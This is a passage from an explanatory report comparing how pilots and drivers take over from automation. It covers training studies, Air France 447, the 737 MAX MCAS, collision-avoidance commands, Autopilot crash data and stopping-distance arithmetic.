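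The pilots' manual flying skills held up better than their thinking skills. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off, but the group's ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew the approach without those aids, none strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

Navigation was much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate with radio beacons early in their careers, but none still practised it without a computer-drawn course. Nearly all could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but they had trouble when they had to keep track of the next step themselves. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors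 the researchers recorded.

For the instrument failures, the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally alerts pilots to these faults. All 16 pilots said something was wrong when one altimeter began to lag. But only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow or climb until the stall warning sounded. Half of them set it off at least four times.

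Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. This comparison is too small to show that such practice is useless, and the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that pilots can handle a problem because their training included it.

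A similar worry about drivers dates from the 1990s. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, an editorial on ergonomics research, says that in 1996 Stanton and Marsden drew four warnings from aviation: disappointing benefits, unreliable equipment, fading driver skills and designs that cause errors. It claims that all four have come true, and cites the Tesla crash with a lorry and the Uber crash in Tempe. Neither crash is good evidence that drivers' skills have faded, because in both the person at the wheel apparently failed to notice the hazard in time.

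Drivers who use Level 2 automation still steer by hand on many roads, so they probably keep the physical skill. If they resemble pilots, they are more likely to lose the ability to keep track of surrounding traffic and work out what will happen next. Practising with the automation off may help preserve that ability.

### What drivers should know

Casner and Hutchins proposed minimum standards for drivers in 2019. They had gone through airline training and once had to draw an aircraft's systems from memory, which they thought was pointless. They wanted drivers to learn only what would help them understand an unfamiliar situation and choose what to do, including general principles that carry over to a rented or borrowed car. Their 26 items fall into three groups, covering the automation, the driver and the changed task of driving. The table combines related items.

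| What a driver should know | Why |
|---|---|
| **The automation** | |
| Which functions the car has and which part of driving each handles | A "lane-keeping" system may steer, correct a drift or only sound a warning |
| How to switch each function on and off, when the car does so itself, and how to tell what is active | A function can switch itself off with only a subtle sign |
| Which cameras and sensors each function needs, what can disable them, how to recognise a fault, and why to inspect them before driving | Mud can disable a radar, and a mattress on the roof can block a camera |
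| Each function has situations it cannot handle, some unknown even to its engineers | No manual can list them all |
| A software update can change how the car behaves | What the driver learned earlier may no longer be true |
| **The driver** | |
| People forget details about the car, even after learning them well | The driver has to check the display |
| People overestimate their attention, and experienced pilots and drivers miss things in front of them | Drivers assume they will notice anything unusual |
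| Vigilance drops within about 15–20 minutes, and automation adds to inattention and drowsiness | A tired driver may switch the system on just when they need to stay involved |
| People are bad at spotting changes after looking away for a few seconds | A quick look back at the road may not be enough |
| People come to rely on warnings and watch less | The warning may fail |
| People overestimate their ability to take over, and in trouble they overlook options and react late | Choosing between several responses takes longer than making a single known one |
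| **The task** | |
| The car cannot drive itself for any length of time, and the driver will probably be responsible for what happens | The driver remains in charge |
| The functions are optional tools, and neither their presence nor their price is a reason to use them | The driver should have a purpose for using them |
| It helps to decide when to use them before getting in | It is easier to think this through outside the car |

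The item on warnings comes from a 1988 crash that killed fourteen people. The airline crew chatted before takeoff and forgot to set the wing flaps, and the alarm that should have alerted them to the mistake was not working.

Casner and Hutchins base their case on the history of airline safety. The US crash rate stopped falling in the late 1960s, and neither better autopilots nor collision and terrain warnings improved it immediately. The rate fell again in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines brought research on people and automation into their training. Casner and Hutchins credit the training, and point out that the cockpit and the rules hardly changed in those years.

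Training probably helped, and the timing fits, but that does not prove it was the cause. US airlines were also fitting better terrain warning systems, which the FAA made compulsory in 2000, and learning more from records of ordinary flights. Yearly crash counts cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of these other changes.

Some of the standards are also more likely to work than others. A driver who learns that mud can block the radar can wipe it off, but it is less clear what a driver can do about vigilance fading after 20 minutes, other than switch the system off. Casner and Hutchins admitted that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has no history of success, but still thought it worth trying. They also acknowledged that teenagers who took traditional driver education seemed to crash about as often as those who did not. They hoped training for automation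 would be different, because a learner who sees the system do something unexpected gets immediate proof that it needs watching.

### Training for a prompted takeover

Researchers have mostly tested driver training in simulators, comparing how quickly and smoothly people take over control. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 48 people in China into three groups of 16. All had held a licence for less than a year, and none had used driving automation.

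The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. The second group also discussed crashes, studied the limits of Level 3 automation and the effects of distraction, and learned about their legal responsibilities. Their lesson used a 1987 airline crash as an example of what can happen when people are interrupted. The third group received the same lessons and then practised taking over from the automation. They learned to leave their non-driving task and scan the road and mirrors, disengage the automation with the controls or a button, and then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They practised this four times, with feedback after each attempt.

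Each driver then had to take over four times while doing sums or a memory task on a screen. The car gave six or ten seconds' notice of roadworks or thick fog. Both better-trained groups looked up sooner and took over about 0.8 seconds faster than the baseline group. At the road's 120 km/h speed limit, a car covers about 27 metres in that time.

Hands-on practice made drivers no faster than the classroom lesson did, but it lowered their reported workload. Only the practised group kept closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group, and they also spent more time than the other groups looking at the mirrors and roadside before the alert. Trust in the automation was about the same in all three groups, so fear of it does not explain the trained drivers' behaviour.

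The trained groups may have had other advantages. They had just heard a lecture on crashes and liability, and may have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. The practised group had also rehearsed the manoeuvre they were about to perform, much as pilots do before a scheduled check. Wang and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledged that they did not know how long the benefit would last.

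Part of the gain also came because practised drivers kept looking up from their sums, so they completed fewer than either of the other groups. Looking up may be wise, but it partly defeats the purpose of a Level 3 system, which carmakers sell by telling owners that they can stop watching.

### Takeover checklists

A pilot taking control from a colleague follows a set sequence of words and checks. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020), a report for the RAC Foundation, researchers at Nottingham gave drivers a similar routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover". Emily Shaw designed it as a standard operating procedure, and the University of Nottingham (2020) compared it to "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British drivers already know.

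The study put two groups of experienced drivers in a Level 3 simulator, where they could use a phone, tablet or laptop during the automated part of the journey. One group had behavioural training that included the checklist, and the other read an operating manual, according to the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's summary of the study, *Driver training for future automated vehicles*. The table gives the average results reported in that summary.

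| After the car asked the driver to take over | CHAT training | Operating manual |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Kept glancing at the other task for | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

The Road Safety Knowledge Centre says the manual group took almost ten times longer to give driving their full attention, although its own figures work out at about six times. A driver who can wait 21 seconds before looking up has plenty of notice. In the Chinese experiment's shorter takeovers, even the CHAT group, at 7.3 seconds, would have been too late. The routine may suit a planned handover before a motorway exit, where a driver has time to check the mirrors and settle into the seat.

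Merriman and colleagues (2023), whose group also includes Stanton, taught drivers a longer sequence called RUDPA: recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act. It resembles the memory aids that airline crews use to make decisions. Wang and colleagues report that this training, which also used videos, improved drivers' understanding of the automation and their later behaviour with it.

The surprised pilots struggled with the first two steps, recognising and understanding, so these are probably the most useful to teach. But something has to prompt a driver to start the routine. An alert can do that in a Level 3 car, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to recognise the problem before thinking to use the routine.

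### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Most training for drivers of partially automated cars focuses on what the system cannot do. In a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) found mixed evidence that knowing these limits changes how much drivers rely on the system, and questioned whether the approach is practical. For example, a driver can know that the system depends on lane markings and still not notice when they are fading.

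She and Birsen Donmez then compared lessons about the system's limits, lessons about the driver's responsibility, and no training. Participants drove a simulator with driving assistance and a system that monitored their attention. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), they reported benefits from teaching responsibility but not from teaching limits. Training helped less in events it had not covered, the same weakness that Casner found in pilots.

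Researchers in Japan got a different result with 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. Each had a briefing of about five minutes. One group learned how the system sensed its surroundings and why it might fail, another learned mainly about its limits, and a third heard only the basic instructions. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the system could handle, and an alert signaled the driver to take over.

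The group that had learned how the system worked had a median takeover time of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the group taught about its limits. The group given a basic explanation, of the sort a buyer might get today, took 2.7 seconds, but its difference from the fastest group was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show that teaching drivers how the system works leads to faster takeovers than a basic explanation does. The fastest group had also spent more time looking at the display that showed what the automation was doing.

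Virginia Tech's Safe-D research programme found no difference in knowledge, trust or performance between types of training. Its researchers thought one type would not suit everyone. The results do not yet favour any particular type, and the groups in these experiments were often so small that a few slow drivers could affect the results.

Drivers can also be trained by letting them make mistakes in a simulator. In a 2024 experiment with 36 participants, a programme built on mistakes, mentoring and mastery helped drivers take back control when a Level 2 system reached its limits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* describes a cheaper version for staff who supervise automated transit vehicles, which uses errors to teach them to anticipate hazards and maintain attention. It reports significant improvement among the federal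 employees who tried the training. These programmes come closest to pilots' simulator training because they let people make mistakes safely.

### Attention after the lesson

Training can affect where drivers look, at least for a while. In Wang's experiment, the share of time spent looking at the road before the alert was 11 and 13 percentage points higher in the two trained groups than in the baseline group. But the experiment tested drivers on only one drive, on the same day as the lesson. The effect on how widely drivers scanned the scene disappeared when they could not control the pace of the on-screen task or pause it.

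The five-minute Japanese briefings had no clear effect on how much drivers' minds wandered. Drivers in the basic group estimated that they had spent 28% of the automated drive thinking about something else, compared with 29% for those taught how the system worked and 39% for those taught about its limits. The differences could be due to chance, and people remember their own daydreams imperfectly. In all three groups, average trust was higher after the drive than before the briefing. Drivers whose trust rose more tended to report more daydreaming, though the link was weak.

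Longer experience with the automation may matter more than any briefing. Safe-D found that drivers' behaviour and attitudes changed with time and experience, while their knowledge stayed the same. The volunteers who borrowed Volvos in Reagan's field trial let go of the wheel more as the weeks passed, though they had probably not forgotten who was responsible.

A fair test of training would compare how trained and untrained people drive several months later, but none of these takeover experiments did that. They support teaching drivers how the system works and having them rehearse what to do after an alert. They don't show that a trained driver will keep watching a quiet road for an hour. Professional pilots don't reliably stay that attentive either, even with a simulator session every six or twelve months.

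### Getting drivers to take the training

Training can only help drivers who take it. Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether drivers would do so without being told to. They asked volunteers to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E with partial automation along a 107-mile route, and told them the car was a prototype. Half the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the road. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

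More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and drivers were more likely to report using them than the video or flip-book. Between 66% and 74% said they would use each kind of training in a rental car, though they might not do so in practice. The researchers chose a quiet route and placed the lessons on straight stretches with no merging traffic, which would be harder for a carmaker to do everywhere. They did not test whether the lessons made anyone safer.

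Owners in the project's focus groups liked learning in the car but rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. An earlier survey cited by Casner and Hutchins found that 52% of drivers preferred to learn at the dealership. The findings may differ because people like the general idea of being taught but are put off when they picture a salesperson in the car with them.

A carmaker could instead require drivers to complete a lesson before the system will switch on. The short video for Super Cruise is a mild version of this. Tesla set a stricter condition in 2021, when it began offering a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system for city streets, to owners whose cars had scored their driving as safe over at least 100 miles. The score depended mainly on habits such as hard braking and following too closely, so it was a poor measure of how well someone would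 supervise automation. Tesla dropped the condition in late 2022.

Governments have mostly recommended driver training rather than required it. Wang and colleagues cite the US association of licensing authorities, which wants driver education to cover automation, and Britain's transport department, which suggested lessons in the car and demonstrations at the point of sale. China appears to have gone further. Wang and colleagues say its Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 "mandating" that carmakers train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. It is unclear from their description whether the guidelines are legally binding or whether drivers must pass a test before using the system.

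A compulsory test at delivery would reach owners who ignore optional lessons, but it would not reach anyone else who borrows the car unless the system could recognise who was driving. It would also go out of date, because a software update can change how the car behaves after the owner has passed the test. Pilots, by contrast, return to the simulator on a schedule.

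## How much time is there to take over, in the air and on the road?

Training only helps if there is time to use it. Pilots sometimes have only a few seconds to take over, and drivers often have more than one second. The usual reason for doubting that cockpit experience applies to the road is Casner's remark that pilots have minutes and drivers have one second. He was comparing an airliner in cruise with a car about to hit something, and he is broadly right about those two cases.

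Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control. The takeover window is how long the situation allows, from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which action still prevents harm. Someone who already knows what to do may need only a few seconds, but a pilot who misunderstands the problem can run out of time even when the window lasts minutes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain took a rest break. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

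| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps pulling up |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
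| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The pilot flying took the controls immediately, so he would have scored very well in a driving experiment that timed only the first input. But his inputs were large and inappropriate, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). The BEA found that the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

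The crew therefore had much less than four minutes for an easy recovery. In the first 46 seconds they needed to keep the aircraft steady, recognise that they had lost their airspeed readings and, if necessary, use the pitch and thrust settings in the procedure. After that they had to recognise a stall and recover from it, which was much harder. They apparently never understood that the aircraft had stalled, so they never tried to recover from the stall.

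The disconnection warning prompted the pilots to take over, but neither it nor the several messages that followed clearly indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but neither had practised it, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The pilots in Casner's study had similar trouble when emergencies they had practised came as a surprise.

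The stall warning was also misleading. The aircraft's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without them. It therefore stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

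On the cockpit recording, the pilot monitoring mentions "alternate law", the backup mode that lacks the normal protection against stalling, eleven seconds after the disconnection. This suggests the pilots knew that a protective system had disengaged, although Scientific American says they did not and uses the accident as an example of mode confusion. The BEA thought the crew may have struggled to understand what the change implied. They could read the mode's name without knowing how to respond, like the simulator pilots who looked at the wrong descent mode.

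The second pilot did not save the flight either, although he noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough to deal with the immediate problem. When he finally took control, he did not announce it, and his colleague took it back, also without saying so.

One accident cannot show that extra time is worthless. According to the BEA, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and failed to use the procedure, but had not crashed. At high altitude, pilots can take time to diagnose a problem if they keep the airliner roughly on its existing path. The crew of Air France 447 ran out of time because their first few seconds of manual flying made the original problem much worse.

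### The delays that certification allows for

Engineers who certify an autopilot have to decide how long a pilot might take to respond if it fails. In the US, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* prohibits even a malfunctioning autopilot from creating hazardous deviations from the flight path, assuming that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular, expresses this in seconds. Test pilots introduce a fault, wait until an ordinary pilot would recognise it, and then wait a little longer before starting to recover.

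| Phase of flight | Delay between recognition and action |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

For a fault that suddenly pushes the controls to their limit, manufacturers should normally allow at least one second for recognition. That makes a total of at least four seconds in cruise and two on approach. A slow drift takes longer to notice. In cruise, the FAA lets manufacturers assume that an altitude alert will reveal a vertical drift, but warns that a sideways drift may go unnoticed for a significant time.

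These figures are a requirement on the aircraft, not a measure of how fast pilots react. The aircraft has to remain recoverable after the pilot has done nothing for that long. The pilot must then be able to return it to a normal attitude without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls. The tests should also use the most critical combination of weight, speed, altitude and power. The manufacturer does not have to prove that a pilot who takes ten seconds in cruise can recover, although that pilot may well do so.

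The FAA justifies the shorter delay on approach by assuming that pilots monitor the aircraft carefully during that phase. This assumption is reasonable for a sudden fault, which pilots would feel, but more doubtful for a slow change, like the loss of speed on the Asiana approach.

Manufacturers also use the delays to work out the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot. They simulate the worst failure during an approach, add the delay and measure how far the aircraft sinks below its path before the pilot recovers. If it would sink too far, the pilot must switch the autopilot off higher up. For landings in poor visibility, aircraft may use several autopilots at once, so a failure in one has little or no effect on the path. This is close to Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop too fast for a person to handle.

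A carmaker could do the same by having test drivers wait a realistic time before taking over after each kind of failure, and then restricting a Level 2 system to roads and speeds at which they could still recover. Choosing the delay would be harder, since a motorway driver may have had nothing to do for an hour.

The FAA also wants the crew to know about some problems before they have to take over. A section nicknamed "bark before bite" covers alerts for conditions that could cause a large jolt if the autopilot disconnected. For example, an autopilot can compensate for ice on the wings so well that the pilot doesn't notice the change in how the aircraft flies, and the aircraft is then difficult to fly when the autopilot disconnects.

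### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, so it was not an autopilot, but a fault in it also required pilots to intervene unexpectedly. If a sensor measured an angle of attack above a set threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

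A single faulty sensor could set this off, as happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing had expected pilots to do.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. That procedure, for a runaway stabiliser, includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. On that basis it classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the safety requirements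 were, so optimistic assumptions about how pilots would respond could lead directly to a less robust design.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor that caused it. On the real flights, the same sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to find the one urgent problem among several alarming symptoms.

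Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off for good. They finished the flight by trimming manually.
- The crew of flight 610 countered the movements with the switches on the control wheel. The movements came more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the final few.
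- On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. The crew soon appear to have switched off the electric trim, but with the nose still trimmed down they had to keep pulling on the controls. The switches were apparently back on by the last half-minute, when MCAS moved the tail again and the aircraft dived.

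The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had minutes to respond, but the problem kept coming back while they were trying to understand it. The Lion Air crew repeatedly took an action that worked for a few seconds, and the Ethiopian crew seem to have found the correct switches, so slowness alone does not explain the crashes.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers re-examine similar assumptions, and to develop better ways of testing them. It also wanted aircraft systems to show pilots which action was most urgent. Robert Sumwalt, the former US Airways captain who had written about cockpit monitoring in 2002, signed the recommendations as the board's chairman.

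For comparisons with driving, the weakness in Boeing's test matters as much as the missing seconds. People can look quick in a simulator when it gives them one clear symptom and one obvious response, and many experiments on driver takeovers test people in much the same way.

### Collision-avoidance commands

Pilots have much less time when another aircraft is on a collision course, but deciding what to do is also much simpler. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew about the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a command such as "climb, climb" and shows how fast to climb, usually about 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

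The system's designers assumed that the pilot flying would start the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half if the system later strengthens or reverses the command. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

The crew need to recognise a distinctive voice command and fly a manoeuvre they have practised in the simulator. They do not have to find the other aircraft, judge its course or choose which way to go. Airlines train pilots to obey the command even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew followed the controller and descended despite their equipment's command to climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own system's command, and the two collided, killing 71 people.

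Even this five-second window therefore depends on more than a loud alert. Pilots also need to have settled in advance whom they will obey.

### How quickly drivers respond

Most research on takeover time in cars concerns prompted takeovers in simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and later when they were holding a phone or doing a task that required them to look away. They also responded sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that a driver who has never had one would be slower.

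Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found a much wider range in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in a motorway simulator. Nothing dangerous was happening, so they could take their time, and the slowest figure does not mean that a driver would need 25 seconds to brake for a stopped lorry. The results show that people take very different amounts of time when nobody tells them to hurry, and a car designed around the average would start the handover too late for many of them.

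An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is also weak evidence of how well the person drives afterwards. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to settle into stable steering after resuming control. In Wang's training experiment, the drivers who took over sooner did not all steer better.

In some crashes, the driver may have taken over without noticing. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) identified 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 43 of them, the crash happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver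 turned the wheel and then resumed it, which would make this mistake less dangerous.

These drivers had a very short takeover time in the narrow sense, since their hands had already overridden the system. Like the Air France pilot, they controlled the machine without understanding its state. An experiment that measures only the time to the first steering input would miss both problems.

### Ten seconds at Level 3

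UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 lane-keeping systems, gives drivers longer than the average takeover time. The system issues a transition demand when the driver must take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to slow to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It may begin earlier if the car or the system has a severe failure.

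The ten seconds are meant for handing control to the driver, and the regulation requires the system to keep driving while it waits. At 72 mph, a car travels about 322 metres in that time, so a driver who used all of it would take over far too late to avoid an obstacle 150 metres ahead. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve on its own.

The slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed the ten-second deadline. A Level 3 car should then stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway but is better than leaving the car uncontrolled. A Level 2 car may give no warning, so the ten-second rule doesn't show that its driver has ten seconds to take over.

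### What drivers could have seen before Autopilot crashes

For Level 2, the best evidence on how long drivers have to take over comes from real crashes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. The agency studied 143 of these crashes in detail, and for 109 it had enough data to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

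| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds. Casner's one second would be too long for a few of these drivers and far too short for most. NHTSA concluded that there was a pattern of frontal crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided. This conflicts with Norman's estimate of at least ten seconds, which would imply that most of these drivers had no realistic chance.

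Few of the drivers used the time they had. In a group of 135 crashes with suitable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across the road. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

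In an earlier set of 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes, the car seldom gave drivers a useful warning. NHTSA found that the forward collision warning sounded in most of them, but only immediately before impact, and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required.

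These visibility times may overstate how much warning drivers had, because analysts who know that a crash is coming can find the hazard in a video more easily than a driver can on the road. A lorry 250 metres ahead may be plainly visible, but at that distance it can take a moment to see that it has stopped. The sample also contains only crashes, which leaves out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. It therefore cannot show how often Level 2 drivers get five seconds' notice or how often they respond in time.

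A driver who is watching should usually avoid a crash when there is a long window to take over. The crashes that happened anyway suggest that inattention, or a mistaken belief that the car would brake, accounted for more of them than lack of time did.

### Stopping from 72 mph

To estimate how far ahead a driver must react to a stationary vehicle, suppose a car is travelling at 72 mph (32.2 metres per second) on a straight, level, dry road. The automation does not slow the car, and the driver brakes without swerving. Hard braking at 0.7 g slows the car by about 6.9 metres per second every second.

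The total distance is the distance covered before braking plus the distance covered while braking:

distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 32.2 metres per second, the car travels about 87 metres during the driver's 2.7-second response and another 75 metres while braking to a stop. Without braking, it would cover those 162 metres in about five seconds.

| Response time | Example | Distance needed | Time to collision needed |
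|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A driver already watching and ready to brake | 108 metres | 3.3 seconds |
| 2.7 seconds | The average in Zhang's meta-analysis | 162 metres | 5.0 seconds |
| 5 seconds | A driver who is slow to recognise the problem | 236 metres | 7.3 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Norman's minimum | 397 metres | 12.3 seconds |
| 25.7 seconds | The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 903 metres | 28.0 seconds |

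Each extra second of response adds 32 metres to the stopping distance. Braking itself takes up about 2.3 seconds of the time to collision, so at this speed even a driver who responded instantly could not stop in time for a hazard less than 2.3 seconds away. At 36 mph, a driver with the same 2.7-second response needs only 3.9 seconds. On a wet road that allows braking at 0.4 g, that driver at 72 mph needs 6.8 seconds and about 219 metres.

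A driver who reacts too late to stop may still reduce the harm. If the obstacle is five seconds away and the driver takes four seconds to brake, the car hits it at about 54 mph instead of 72. That could still kill someone, but the car has lost over 40% of its kinetic energy. Steering into an empty lane might avoid the crash in less distance than braking, though a driver who has just looked up may not know whether the lane is empty.

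The 2.7-second average is probably too optimistic for an unprompted takeover. Most of the experiments behind it timed drivers from the moment the car sounded an alert. For a Level 2 driver, the time starts when the hazard comes into view, whether or not the driver is looking. If the driver has just begun a three-second glance at a phone and then needs 2.7 seconds to respond, the obstacle has to be about eight seconds away for the car to stop in time. A driver who sees the obstacle but waits two seconds for the car to brake, as some drivers in Victor's test-track experiments may have done, travels another 64 metres.

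On these assumptions, a driver with the average response time could have stopped in time in the 59 Autopilot crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. An alert driver with a one-second response could also have done so in some of the 42 crashes in the next group. This is a rough guide, because the cars were not all travelling at 72 mph on dry roads. At lower speeds, drivers would have needed less time.

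By the same formula, braking from 40 mph would have taken up about 1.3 seconds of the time to collision in the Uber crash. The sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which would have left about 4.3 seconds to respond. A human driver might not have seen her that early in the dark, but this rough calculation supports the NTSB's view of what an attentive operator could have done.

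### Prompts and rehearsed actions

For most of a flight, pilots have longer to take over than drivers do, but the time available is a poor guide to how difficult a takeover will be. The difficulty also depends on whether something alerts the person and whether they have practised the right response.

| Situation | Time | Prompted? | Response rehearsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning; 4 minutes 23 seconds to impact | Yes, but without a clear diagnosis | Partly, but not at high altitude |
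| Autopilot fault in cruise | 3-second delay after recognition, assumed in certification | By an alert, the instruments or the aircraft's motion | Yes, disconnecting it and flying by hand |
| Autopilot fault on approach | 1-second delay after recognition, assumed in certification | By an alert, the instruments or the aircraft's motion | Yes, disconnecting it and flying by hand |
| Collision-avoidance command | 5 seconds to begin | Yes, with an instruction | Yes |
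| Unwanted MCAS activation | "Immediate action", assumed by Boeing | By several alerts, none identifying the cause | A general drill, but not with this set of alerts |
| Level 3 car under Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds, normally, before the car starts to stop itself | Yes | Usually not |
| Frontal crashes with Autopilot | Hazard visible for at least 5 seconds in 54% of cases | Often not until just before impact | Braking, but not deciding when the automation has failed |

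The collision-avoidance command is the clearest example of people being able to manage with little time. Pilots have seconds to act, but the command specifies what to do. The Air France and 737 MAX crews had minutes, but they had to work out which of several warnings mattered. A clearer indication of the problem might have helped them more than another minute.

Drivers brake every day, so their response to a stopped vehicle is already well rehearsed. At Level 2 they often lack a prompt to brake, and practising braking would not provide one.

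An earlier alert would help, but the car can only warn about a hazard it has detected. If it detects a stopped lorry reliably from 160 metres away, it can usually brake for it too. The danger remains when the car detects the lorry only at the last second, or not at all. Its forward-facing sensors then can't trigger a warning in time, so the driver has to be watching the road before the lorry appears.

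## Can a camera and an alert do the second pilot's work?

A car with Level 2 automation may detect a stopped lorry too late or not at all, so the driver has to be watching the road before the lorry comes into view. In an airliner, the pilot monitoring might notice that the other pilot had stopped looking and say so. Most drivers have nobody to do this, so carmakers now fit driver monitoring systems. These usually use a camera to track the driver's face and give an alert when the driver looks away for too long.

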